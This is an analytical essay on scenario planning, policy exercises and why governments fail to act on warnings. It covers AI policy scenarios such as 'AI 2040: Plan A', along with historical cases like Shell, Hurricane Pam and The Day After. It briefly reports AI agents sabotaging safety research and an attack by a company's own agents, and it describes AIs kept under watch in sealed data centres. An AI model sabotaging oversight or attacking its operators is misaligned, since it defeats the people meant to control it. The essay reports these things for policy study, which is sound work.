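European exercises reached more people in power. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had funded, to carry out cyberattacks. If the ministers acted against its developer, they would be admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second round, another developer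 released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressure on a single company no longer helped.

The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were facing one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. They concluded that governments need thresholds in advance and technical staff who can evaluate a model independently. In Canada, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that the think tank held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister.

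It is harder to say whether any of this changed the participants. In RAND's method, notetakers record the discussion, and the facilitator ends the game by asking players to reconsider their first decisions. Analysts then pick out the questions, capabilities and plans that seemed most important. They do not test players' knowledge before and after the game, or compare players with officials who spent the two hours reading a briefing. The facilitators of another AI role-playing game reviewed 43 sessions held over four years, but they too drew on their own experience of running it.

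The design also makes some conclusions likely. People who face a sudden crisis without a plan will probably say that they need one. RAND chose the loss of control over AI because the danger could be very large, not because it had shown the event to be likely. The more specific findings, such as the conflict between confronting China and asking for its help, are more informative. A better way to measure success would be to check a year later whether the participants' departments had agreed on a threshold or hired an evaluator, and to compare them with similar departments that had not taken part.

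### A plan for reaching 2040

The AI Futures Project's recommendation scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026, applies scenario scrutiny to a whole strategy. According to the project's launch post, *AI 2040*, superintelligence in the story would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, explains its main assumption in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Plan A assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while everyone else behaves as they naturally would and tries to thwart the Americans when that benefits them. The plan therefore has to work even if China cheats, but it doesn't have to work if the American president makes foolish decisions.

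In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI incidents convinces the president that the race is out of control. He proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts because it shares some of these fears and is also behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Neither country trusts the other, and so they agree on rules that each can check:

- They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.
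- They use sales records and the enormous power consumption of large data centres to find existing chips. The authors estimate that this would locate 98.5% of them.
- They move these chips to licensed data centres, where inspectors from both countries can monitor what the chips are doing.

The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop. According to a summary of Kokotajlo's interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

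The plan tries to finish its work within a decade or two because its authors expect the deal to weaken with time. Arms control treaties tend to collapse, as New START did after the war in Ukraine began. China might also hide 1.5% of its chips and train a dangerous AI in secret, though the authors think it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage that way. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train such systems on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

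In the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems that match the best human experts. These systems work on alignment inside sealed data centres, where guards and other AIs watch them. By 2040 people trust the resulting AIs enough to give them final control over things like nuclear weapons, although human leaders still make everyday policy.

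Kokotajlo summarises the plan in four principles: the countries buy time, publish all their AI research, spread access to AI widely, and make the process reversible. The last came from asking what would happen if the deal failed. By then the world would have far more computing power, perhaps 10 or even 100 times as much, so a new race would go faster than the one the deal had stopped. The countries would therefore destroy the data centres built since the deal if it broke down.

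The economic part of the plan also follows each solution to the next problem it creates. The AIs make the economy grow so fast that the growth becomes dangerous. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would rise by a factor of 2.5/2, or 1.25, each year. After ten years the ratio would be about nine times as large, and China would have good reason to be afraid. The countries therefore limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and everyone receives a share of the new wealth.

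The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 4% to 17% chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe.

### Criticism of the plan

Readers objected most to its politics. One commenter on the launch post argued that the story depends on American leaders accepting, by 2028, that AI policy and China policy are inseparable, although most politicians treat them as separate. The commenter also asked why the government doesn't take over the AI companies, since voters dislike them and a candidate who promised to seize them could beat one who promised a complicated treaty.

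A consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts expects AI to cause serious conflict inside both the United States and China before superintelligence arrives. The consultant predicts that Republicans and Democrats will each fear that the other side will use AI against them, and that Chinese leaders will worry about keeping control of their population. The consultant argues that these fears could make both governments cautious even without a treaty, and that a treaty would last longer if it grew out of existing domestic laws. The project asked for this criticism to appear alongside the launch.

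Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. That is a fair defence of publishing the plan, but it doesn't answer the objection. Under scenario scrutiny, a plan has a weakness if an important actor ignores its own incentives for no clear reason, and *AI 2040* exempts the American government from this test. *AI 2040* is open about the exemption, so it isn't misleading. But the story cannot show that the plan would survive Congress, an election or a president who rejects a slowdown, as Trump did that September. Showing that would require another version in which American politicians also behave naturally.

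Kokotajlo has since moved towards the critics on one point. In the interview with Rodriguez, recorded less than three weeks after publication, he favoured American regulation first, followed by an invitation for China to match it. He thinks much of China's progress depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China. This makes the first step easier because only one government has to act, but the plan assumes that the American government will use good judgement.

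The consultant also called *AI 2040* an "optimistic forecast", a mixture of what its authors want and what they consider realistic, and readers cannot always tell the two apart. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039 and hand over power in 2040. The authors may want this to happen so quickly, or they may think nothing slower is feasible. The plan also includes "five centuries in five years" of progress. The consultant doubts that anyone wants this, and people may now think even safety advocates favour such speed. The consultant advised removing every date after the deal.

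The plan's timing is flexible, but many people will see only its title, which gives a date. Alexander writes that superintelligence follows soon after the handover only to keep the story moving, and that humanity should wait until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long. The pause can also continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment.

Kokotajlo strongly disagreed with another criticism, that the plan too readily assumes a sudden surge in AI capabilities. He replied that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and that the use of AI in AI research was already an important real-world effect. If the consultant is right that control over AI will shift gradually over 10 or 20 years, there is less need to build an inspection system quickly.

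Alexander offers a more modest reason to publish the plan. He wants readers to use it as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes to ban data centres or relax safety rules, readers can ask where that would lead and whether it would end better than Plan A. The plan can serve this purpose even if it is unlikely to happen, but other people would have to describe their plans in similar detail, which the contest suggests few will do. The scenario also includes less detailed alternatives, which Timewell lists as sabotaging China, spending some of America's lead on safety, racing at full speed, and halting AI indefinitely.

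### Preparing for several futures

European policymakers have less control over whether any of this happens. For them, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether AI research speeds itself up or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or many compete. In "Plateau", AI companies run out of good training data and investors lose interest. In one ending, cheap, useful AI spreads calmly through society. In the other, a late breakthrough leads to powerful models that anyone can download, followed by a wave of automated hacking.

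To build the set, the Centre for Future Generations reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, ruling out an arms race without automated AI research removes 128 combinations. The team then grouped the rest into about ten types.

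The team based some of these choices on usefulness rather than likelihood. It left out futures in which powerful downloadable models cause no large-scale misuse, because it thought misuse mattered more for policy. The share of scenarios that end badly is therefore not an estimate of how likely a bad outcome is.

The Centre for Future Generations recommends some measures for Europe that should help whatever happens, including paying AI experts in government almost as much as companies do. The invented scores below, where higher is better, show when such a policy is worth choosing.

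| Policy | AI progress stalls | AI speeds up AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in small, local AI models | 8 | 1 |
| Prepare only for rapid progress | 2 | 8 |
| Hire AI experts into government | 6 | 6 |

If p is the probability that progress stalls, the average scores are 1 + 7p for local models, 8 − 6p for preparing for rapid progress, and 6 for hiring experts. Hiring experts is best when p is between 1/3 and 5/7 (about 33% to 71%). A government that is confident about which future it faces does better to prepare specifically for that one. "Plateau" was a reasonable possibility when the team finished writing in April 2025, but progress had not stalled by July 2026, when the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If p has fallen below 1/3, a policy that treats all the scenarios equally has become too cautious in this example. Planners who use a set of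 scenarios still need forecasts to know when to drop one.

### Shell and Mont Fleur

The most famous success of scenario planning is Shell's preparation for the 1973 oil shock. Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work, described it in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). Most oil executives expected demand and supply to keep growing together. In 1972, Wack's team showed Shell's managers that this would require several extremely unlikely conditions at once, including producers willing to pump as much oil as consumers wanted. In other scenarios, countries such as Saudi Arabia earned more than they could spend, so they limited production and prices jumped. In late 1973 Arab producers cut their output, and by January 1974 the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

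Shell's planners later said that the company reacted faster than its competitors, for instance by cutting back plans for new refineries. Wack was more cautious, and estimated that no more than a third of the company's important decision centres were acting on the scenarios before the crisis. He concluded that managers had to change the picture of the world on which they based their decisions, which took more than describing possible futures.

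The Shell story also comes mainly from people who worked on the scenarios and knew how events turned out. Michael Jefferson, a former chief economist at Shell, disputed parts of the popular version in 2012. Others saw the danger without Shell's method, including James Akins, an American official responsible for energy, who published *The Oil Crisis: This Time the Wolf Is Here* in April 1973, six months before the oil shock. No one can say how Shell would have performed without the scenarios, since it also differed from its rivals in its managers, refineries and sources of oil.

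A different kind of exercise took place in South Africa in 1991 and 1992, as apartheid was ending. At the Mont Fleur conference centre near Cape Town, 22 politicians, activists, academics and business people from across the political spectrum worked on scenarios for the next ten years. Adam Kahane, who then worked for Shell, led the discussions. The group gave its four futures memorable names:

- In "Ostrich", the white government avoids a genuine settlement.
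- In "Lame Duck", a weak transitional government can't make decisions.
- In "Icarus", a popular new government spends too much and the economy crashes.
- In "Flight of the Flamingos", the country makes slow progress together.

Participants presented the Mont Fleur scenarios to political and business groups, and a newspaper printed them. "Icarus" was the most surprising, because people on the left had helped to write a warning about their own side's spending. Trevor Manuel, a participant, became finance minister in 1996 and followed a cautious budget policy. In Glennifer Gillespie's *The Footprints of Mont Fleur*, Manuel describes an indirect connection between the scenarios and that policy.

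Manuel's recollection is valuable, but he also faced pressure from investors, international lenders and a weak currency, any of which could have led to the same policy. The political economist Patrick Bond argues in *Elite Transition* (2000) that such exercises drew left-wing leaders towards a compromise that suited business. Bond and Mont Fleur's admirers disagree more about whether the result was good than about whether such meetings had influence. If the meetings did have influence, the discussions may have mattered more than the documents, because opponents wrote the scenarios together. *AI 2040* had six authors from similar circles, so writing it could not build trust between opponents.

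### Studies of scenario planning

Experiments can separate the effect of scenarios from everything else that happens to a company or country. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker tested whether scenarios make people less overconfident. He asked business students to estimate ranges for uncertain quantities and examined how working with scenarios affected those ranges. Most people make such ranges too narrow. Someone who is 90% sure that a price will fall between $40 and $60 is overconfident if ranges like this contain the true price only half the time, and a wider range would better reflect what they know.

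Schoemaker found that scenarios changed people's ranges but also introduced biases. He thought the conjunction fallacy could be useful, because a good story makes an unfamiliar future feel more likely than it is, and this can offset a person's overconfidence in the future they already expect. This works best if people see several different, coherent stories. A single scenario such as *AI 2027* could just as easily replace one overconfident expectation with another.

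Better judgement should eventually improve results, but this is difficult to show. In *Does Scenario Planning Affect Performance?*, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) compared British water companies and information technology consultancies that used scenarios with others in the same industries that did not. They found some signs of better performance among the users, but the pattern varied across industries and measures, and they called the studies exploratory. They also did not assign companies to use scenarios, so well-run companies may have been more likely to plan.

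Meissner and Wulf (2013) avoided that problem in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, an experiment with about 250 management students. They studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same facts are presented as a gain or a loss. For example, someone might approve a plan described as saving 80% of jobs but reject the same plan described as losing 20%. Students who used scenario planning were less affected by the wording and made better decisions on a business case than students who used conventional planning tools.

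These students had no career or budget at stake, and they worked on a problem the researchers had written. Nobody has run a similar experiment on scenario scrutiny of AI policy, though it would be cheap. Researchers could give the same draft law to 40 small teams and ask half of them to write out its consequences month by month and the other half to write an ordinary memo. Experts who don't know which method each team used could then count the serious flaws each team found.

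## Why institutions often fail to act on warnings

A tested plan is useful only if somebody carries it out in time. Governments have received accurate warnings of invasions, floods and epidemics and done little in response. Somebody in the institution must notice the warning, believe it, give it priority over other work and act on it. People who study these failures look for the stage at which the response broke down. The stages fail for different reasons, so making a warning more vivid may not fix the one that is failing.

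### From noticing to acting

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic account of unnoticed warnings. Before Japan attacked the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages, and many signs suggested that war was close. Wohlstetter called the clues that pointed to the attack "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them "noise". Other reports suggested that Japan would attack Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union. After the attack, people could pick out the signals easily because they knew what to look for.

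Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, distinguish signs of danger from warnings. An intercepted message in a file is only a sign until someone draws a conclusion from it and tells a person who could respond. Proctor (2024), in a study of American intelligence, calls this last task explicit warning, which means deliberately persuading people with the authority to act. *AI 2027* states its conclusion openly but addresses everyone, and no particular official has to answer it.

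Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less from analysts who miss the relevant facts.

Dismissing a warning can be reasonable, though. Suppose attacks come in one month out of 100, and a sign appears before 90% of attacks but also in 10% of quiet months. Over 1,000 months, the sign appears before nine of the ten attacks and in 99 of the 990 quiet months, so the chance of an attack when a leader sees it is about 8%. Leaders who always ignore the sign will be right 11 times out of 12, but people will remember them for the attack they missed.

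Betts doubted that better procedures would solve the problem, because leaders have little time for elaborate debates and many remedies create new difficulties. For example, an official assigned to challenge the majority view may prevent complacency, but colleagues can learn to discount the objections because they know that objecting is the official's job.

Other researchers think this kind of account puts too little blame on the people who issue warnings. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*, Christoph Meyer doubted that warnings of war had been as plentiful, accurate and timely as the usual histories claim. He and two colleagues examined four conflicts: Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Their *Warning about war* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2020) compares how the United States, Britain, Germany and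 three international organisations responded to warnings from officials, journalists and aid groups. It treats a warning as an attempt to persuade, whose success depends partly on the conflict, the political situation and the relationship between the source and the recipient. On this view, an official might believe an intelligence agency but discount the same claim from a nonprofit that campaigns on the subject.

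Officials may believe a warning and still not act on it because other warnings compete for the same budget. Suppose an agency believes 20 warnings, each about a different disaster with a 3% chance of happening. Preventing any one of them would cost $10 million and avert $500 million of damage, which is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 2%. But the agency has $50 million, so it can act on only five. If the disasters are independent, the chance that at least one of the other 15 happens is 1 − 0.97¹⁵, or about 37%. If one did, an inquiry would find that the agency had set aside a credible warning, even though it could not have afforded to act on all 20.

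At the last stage, officials who want to act may lack the legal power, money or staff, or they may take the wrong action. The army commander in Hawaii received a warning of possible war ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. He prepared for sabotage by having his aircraft parked close together, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb.

### Specific warnings and general alarms

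Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares intelligence failures with successes and challenges the idea that warnings usually get lost in noise or that analysts fail to "connect the dots". He found that the successes depended on precise intelligence about a particular attack and on decision makers who were willing to listen and respond. In his view, the Americans had neither before Pearl Harbor. Six months later, codebreakers worked out that Japan's next target was the Pacific island of Midway, and roughly when the attack would come. Admiral Chester Nimitz believed them and had his aircraft carriers waiting.

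The intelligence about Midway was a tactical warning. According to Small Wars Journal, tactical warnings concern specific incidents, targets or perpetrators. They let commanders use forces that are already in place. Strategic warnings describe a danger more broadly, so that governments can decide what to prepare for.

*AI 2027* is a strategic warning, although its month-by-month dates make it look tactical. Nimitz had a predicted date for the attack and could position his ships in time. Officials can't use "March 2027" that way, because it is only an estimate of when AI will overtake the best programmers. If Dahl's finding carries over to AI, a scenario document will rarely produce a decision by itself, even if many officials read it.

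A scenario could still make decision makers more receptive to specific evidence when it arrives. An official who has read about an AI sabotaging safety research might take the first real report of such sabotage more seriously. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 partly fits Dahl's account, since it followed a specific attack by the company's own agents, more than a year after *AI 2027*. That one case can't show whether *AI 2027* had made anyone at OpenAI more prepared to respond.

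Scenario writers could also say which observable events should trigger which measures. Proctor distinguishes exploratory warning, which informs strategy and budgets, from transition warning, which tracks a known threat closely so that leaders can tell when to carry out their plans. A scenario is exploratory, but it would lead more easily to transition warning if it specified thresholds, such as the share of AI research done by AI at which government inspections should begin. The European officials who played ministers in a cyberattack exercise wanted such thresholds.

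Waiting for precise evidence is also risky. According to CIA's *Strategic Warning*, the last days or hours before a war do not reliably bring more specific signs, and the timing of an attack is often the hardest thing to judge. A precise warning may also come too late if the response takes long to prepare. Nimitz could act on one because he already had his carriers, but the AI Futures Project thinks the monitoring technology in its Plan A would take a year or two to develop. Governments would have to start that work after only a general warning, the kind Dahl found less useful.

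### Why prevention wins few votes

Officials who prevent a disaster spend money now, and the benefit often comes after they leave office. If the measure works, the disaster doesn't happen, and they usually cannot prove that it would have happened otherwise. As Grabo wrote of successful warnings in *Warning Intelligence*, "A non-event attracts no attention." When a government spends money after a disaster, however, the people who receive it know why they need it.

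In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra tested whether American voters reward spending on disaster relief differently from spending on preparedness. They combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of federal spending and estimates of the damage from storms, floods, fires and earthquakes. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and planning for earthquakes.

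Some counties always favour one party, and some elections go badly for the president's party everywhere. To remove both influences, Healy and Malhotra gave every county and every election year its own constant, so that the estimates depend on changes in spending within a county. In simplified form, their model is:

president's party's vote share = county constant + year constant + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share

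Damage and spending are measured over the three years before the election, as the natural logarithm of dollars per person plus one. The estimates of b and c below are in percentage points of the vote. The last two rows come from a separate model that splits spending by recipient.

| Spending | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All relief | 0.454 | 0.133 |
| All preparedness | −0.136 | 0.104 |
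| Relief paid directly to individuals | 0.522 | 0.129 |
| Collective relief, such as debris removal | −0.051 | 0.160 |

If the government raises relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gains about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. That is roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The effect of preparedness spending on the party's vote is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

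Voters ignored preparedness spending, although it was the better investment. A 1% increase over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million. Each dollar saved about $7.37 within four years. The projects keep preventing damage after that, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar was worth about $15 in total, after allowing for the projects wearing out and for later savings being worth less today. Yet the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

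Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations. Voters did not seem to be forgetting older spending, since the results were similar when the researchers counted only the final year before the election. Voters did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, or larger and more visible projects. Most clearly, they rewarded relief that went directly to individuals. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went directly to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward, for example, a grant to strengthen their own roof.

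These estimates come from observational data, and presidents do not distribute relief at random. Counties that had given the president's party more support received more relief. Healy and Malhotra controlled for earlier votes and, in further checks, for total federal spending, but a county the White House favours may also benefit in ways that don't appear in any budget. The $15 is also an average, so if the government funds the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will achieve less.

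Voters do care about some kinds of prevention. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Travellers could see the security measures, and everyone remembered the attacks. They also describe how quickly such attention can fade. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called hurricane protection the top concern, though the question had changed, which explains part of the fall.

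Knowing what prevention achieves may matter more than having experienced a disaster. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research which found that people opposed this spending because they lacked information or were misinformed about its advantages over relief, not because they lacked personal experience of disasters. This is a reason for scenario writers to spend fewer pages on the catastrophe and more on what a particular measure would prevent. Their task is harder than that of flood engineers, however, because nobody has decades of data to calculate what a dollar of AI safety spending saves.

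### Hurricane Pam

Thirteen months before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, emergency planners rehearsed a very similar disaster there, using an imaginary storm called Pam. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's 2006 report on Katrina, traces the project from its start in 1999.

In the scenario, a slow-moving hurricane flooded the whole city and killed 67,000 people. Between 200,000 and 300,000 people would need to be evacuated after the storm arrived, hospital generators would fail, and many emergency workers would be among the victims. Katrina, which struck on 29 August 2005, caused most of these problems, but it killed fewer than 2,000 people, partly because most residents had already left.

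Officials in Louisiana had wanted a hurricane plan since 1998, when a storm turned away from New Orleans at the last moment. They asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for money in August 2000 and got no reply. FEMA's next director was surprised to learn that no federal plan existed, and work began in late 2001. It then stopped and started because of budget problems, disputes over its scope and the transfer of FEMA staff to homeland security. FEMA found more money in 2004, but the money had to be spent by the end of September. Planners normally write a plan and then test it in an exercise, but this time they were so rushed that they ran the exercise first and wrote the plan from the results.

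FEMA also considered their 14-part proposal too expensive, so the state dropped six parts, including evacuation before the storm. FEMA officials later said that other studies had already covered evacuation. Senator Susan Collins said in Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) that the planners had intended to simulate a storm that breached the levees, but used a less severe one after the cuts.

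More than 300 people took part in the Louisiana hurricane simulation in July 2004, and within a month the contractor had produced a 120-page draft that the planners knew was unfinished. A follow-up session in September 2004 fell through because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. "Money was not available to do the follow-up," FEMA's director, Michael Brown, told reporters after Katrina (Sun Journal, 2005). A federal agency could surely have found $15,000 for something it considered urgent, so this looks more like a failure of priority than a real shortage. Of more than 200 homeland security exercises listed for 2004, only two were about hurricanes, according to PBS (2006). Brown became more interested after visiting Asia in the wake of the December 2004 tsunami, and the real disaster there seems to have moved him more than the simulation did.

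The most important recommendation, from a workshop in late July 2005, was to have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a hurricane arrived. New Orleans had reserved buses but did not have enough qualified drivers, and the group thought it had done less than 10% of the transport planning. No level of government arranged the buses. The contractor delivered a hurried draft of the transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina hit the city.

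Even so, officials made some use of Pam. Brown said that copies of the plan were all over FEMA, and FEMA staff warned on 27 August that Katrina could be worse than the exercise. Rescue crews followed the plan's method of taking people to high ground first so that other teams could move them on to medical centres. State and local officials told the Senate that such ideas had reduced the harm. The people responsible had recognised the danger years earlier, and they failed mainly because they started preparing late and never finished.

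### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) tested the country's response to a pandemic from 13 to 16 August 2019. In the scenario, tourists caught a new strain of influenza in China and carried it around the world. The exercise began at the point in the scenario 47 days after the first American case, with forecasts of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. Nineteen federal agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part.

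Many of the difficulties seen in the 2019 exercise came back in 2020. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes participants who were unsure whether HHS or FEMA was in charge. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no power to assign tasks to other departments. In the exercise, the country could not make enough masks, syringes or medicines, and foreign suppliers were expected to run short as well. States also caused confusion by closing schools at different times.

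HHS made these recommendations, among others:

- The White House budget office and Congress should consider a $10 billion fund for vaccines and supplies against a new virus.
- The government should write rules that let HHS direct and pay for the response to any public health emergency.
- HHS should consider drafting a law to support American production of protective equipment and medicines.

Little time remained to do any of this. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October, and the covering letter of the final version is dated 9 December. Three weeks later, on 30 December, American health officials learned of the outbreak in China, according to the Senate's homeland security committee (HSGAC, 2022). States had said they would use the results to improve their plans. In September, President Trump had ordered work on faster production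 of influenza vaccines, but HHS does not claim that the exercise prompted the order.

The Trump administration took little action on many of the exercise's lessons, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised by HuffPost. This is a rather harsh criticism of what officials did between August and December, because nobody could have passed a law and built mask factories in four months. It is fairer as a criticism of the previous decade. HHS had designed the exercise around problems it met in the 2009 influenza pandemic and later outbreaks of Ebola and Zika, and HSGAC found that experts had been warning about poor planning for decades.

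HHS could not carry out the largest recommendations because only Congress could create the fund or change the law. The wording was also weak, since an official asked to "consider" a measure can comply without adopting it. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed plans and reports from exercises and real emergencies between 2009 and 2019. It recommended that four departments, including HHS, work together to set priorities for exercises and monitor progress. Without that, the same lesson can appear in report after report with nobody responsible for acting on it.

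A standing fund might have helped less than HHS expected. Participants in the exercise feared that emergency money could take two months to arrive after a request to Congress. In 2020 Congress approved $8.3 billion within two weeks of the White House's request, but the White House did not ask until 24 February, eight weeks after health officials learned of the outbreak. Most of the delay came before the request, and leaders who did not yet see the need for the money might have left a standing fund untouched.

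### The warnings nobody remembers

Pam and Crimson Contagion are famous because a real disaster followed each of them. Knowing the outcome also makes the earlier evidence look clearer than it was, an effect called hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told how an event ended judged that ending more likely than people who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch observed in his comment on *Warning about War* that political critics often overlook this bias when they blame leaders for conflicts.

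The choice of cases creates a separate problem. The table divides 1,000 invented warnings by whether the danger was real and whether anyone acted. In this simplified example, acting always prevents the disaster.

| | Institution acted | Institution did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 60 | 40 |
| No real danger | 50 | 850 |

A collection of failures, however large, cannot show how often institutions handle warnings correctly. In the table, institutions acted on 60% of the warnings about real dangers, but a historian who starts from disasters will find only the 40 in the top right corner and may conclude that institutions never listen. The historian would have found the same 40 disasters if only 45 of the dangers had been real and institutions had acted on five of them, a success rate of 11%. The historian also misses the warnings that institutions were right to set aside, which were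 850 of the 890 they set aside in the table.

The contract behind Pam provides an example of the missing cases. It covered FEMA's preparation for both a hurricane in Louisiana and a major earthquake in the New Madrid seismic zone, in the central United States. No such earthquake has happened since, so no inquiry has examined how well officials used the earthquake work. If one does happen, investigators will probably find an earlier warning in the files.

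Research on surprise attacks has the same bias, since scholars have worked mainly from intelligence failures, as *Early Warning Revisited* acknowledges. Meyer and colleagues studied four conflicts in depth, and all four broke out. Dahl improves on this by comparing failures with successes, though he could include only successes that somebody had recognised and made public. Such studies can still explain why a particular response broke down, just as the Senate explained the missing buses. To find out how often warnings work, researchers would need to list them when they are issued, before anyone knows the outcome. This would be easy for published AI scenarios, which carry dates, but many warnings to governments are secret.

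## Exercises, films and reports credited with changing policy

When a policy decision comes shortly after a film, exercise or book, the timing is weak evidence that the work caused the decision. People who think a vivid work can change policy tend to find examples this way, by working backwards from a decision. To credit the work, they also need to show that it reached someone with authority, that this person acted differently because of it, and that other reasons for the decision are less convincing.

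### The Day After

*The Day After* is a television film about how people in Lawrence, Kansas, and nearby Kansas City experience a nuclear war. A doctor treats the injured while dying of radiation sickness, and squatters kill a farmer who survived the missiles. The American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983 to about 100 million people, a record for a television film, according to Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*. Its director, Nicholas Meyer, hoped to reach people who had turned on the television for something lighter, rather than people who already agreed with him.

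Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, treated the film as free advertising. They organised viewing parties, wrote discussion guides and trained local members to speak to reporters. Conservatives expected it to frighten the public into supporting disarmament. But telephone hotlines for distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet, and a George Washington University poll that Overpeck cites found no change in support for the freeze.

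Researchers knew in advance when *The Day After* would be broadcast, so they could question people before and after it. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran random telephone surveys nationwide on the evening of the broadcast. The film did not transform views on nuclear war or weapons. The one surprising change was a gain for President Ronald Reagan, whose policies the director had meant to attack. The researchers called this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, in which people support their leader when they feel threatened.

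Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects by asking different questions. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more and were more likely to say they would take part in activities against it. But they also thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, had less wish to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent one through political action. Witte's model of fear appeals would predict that people who feel this way avoid the subject, yet their intention to act rose. The study measured only intentions, so it doesn't show how many people acted.

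Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak think the publicity and controversy affected them too. If so, studies that compare viewers with non-viewers will underestimate the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that worry rises from 40 to 50 among viewers and from 40 to 48 among everyone else. The comparison gives an effect of 2 points, even if the film and the controversy around it caused the whole rise in both groups. This may be why a quasi-experiment in the thesis *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found no effect of watching.

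However, the news could also have caused a change shared by viewers and non-viewers, so the surveys can't fully separate the film's effect from that of other events that autumn. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and three days after the broadcast it walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles, according to the Reagan Foundation's notes to Reagan's diary.

Reagan saw a tape of the film at Camp David, the presidential retreat, more than five weeks before the public did. In his *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983) for 10 October, he called it powerfully done and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He also wrote that his own reaction was that America had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. People who credit the film with changing him often leave out that reaction.

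Two days before the broadcast, Reagan described the film in his diary as "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that his administration would "take it over" as an argument for its existing policy. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the film and said that nuclear war was unacceptable and that the United States kept its weapons for that reason. The administration's quick response could help explain Reagan's gain in the polls, though the surveys did not test this.

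The larger claim, that the film helped to end the Cold War, appears in the subtitle of a book by David Craig, a television producer and professor interviewed in GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023). Supporters point to the December 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. Meyer has since denied a popular story that the White House sent him a telegram thanking him for his part in the treaty.

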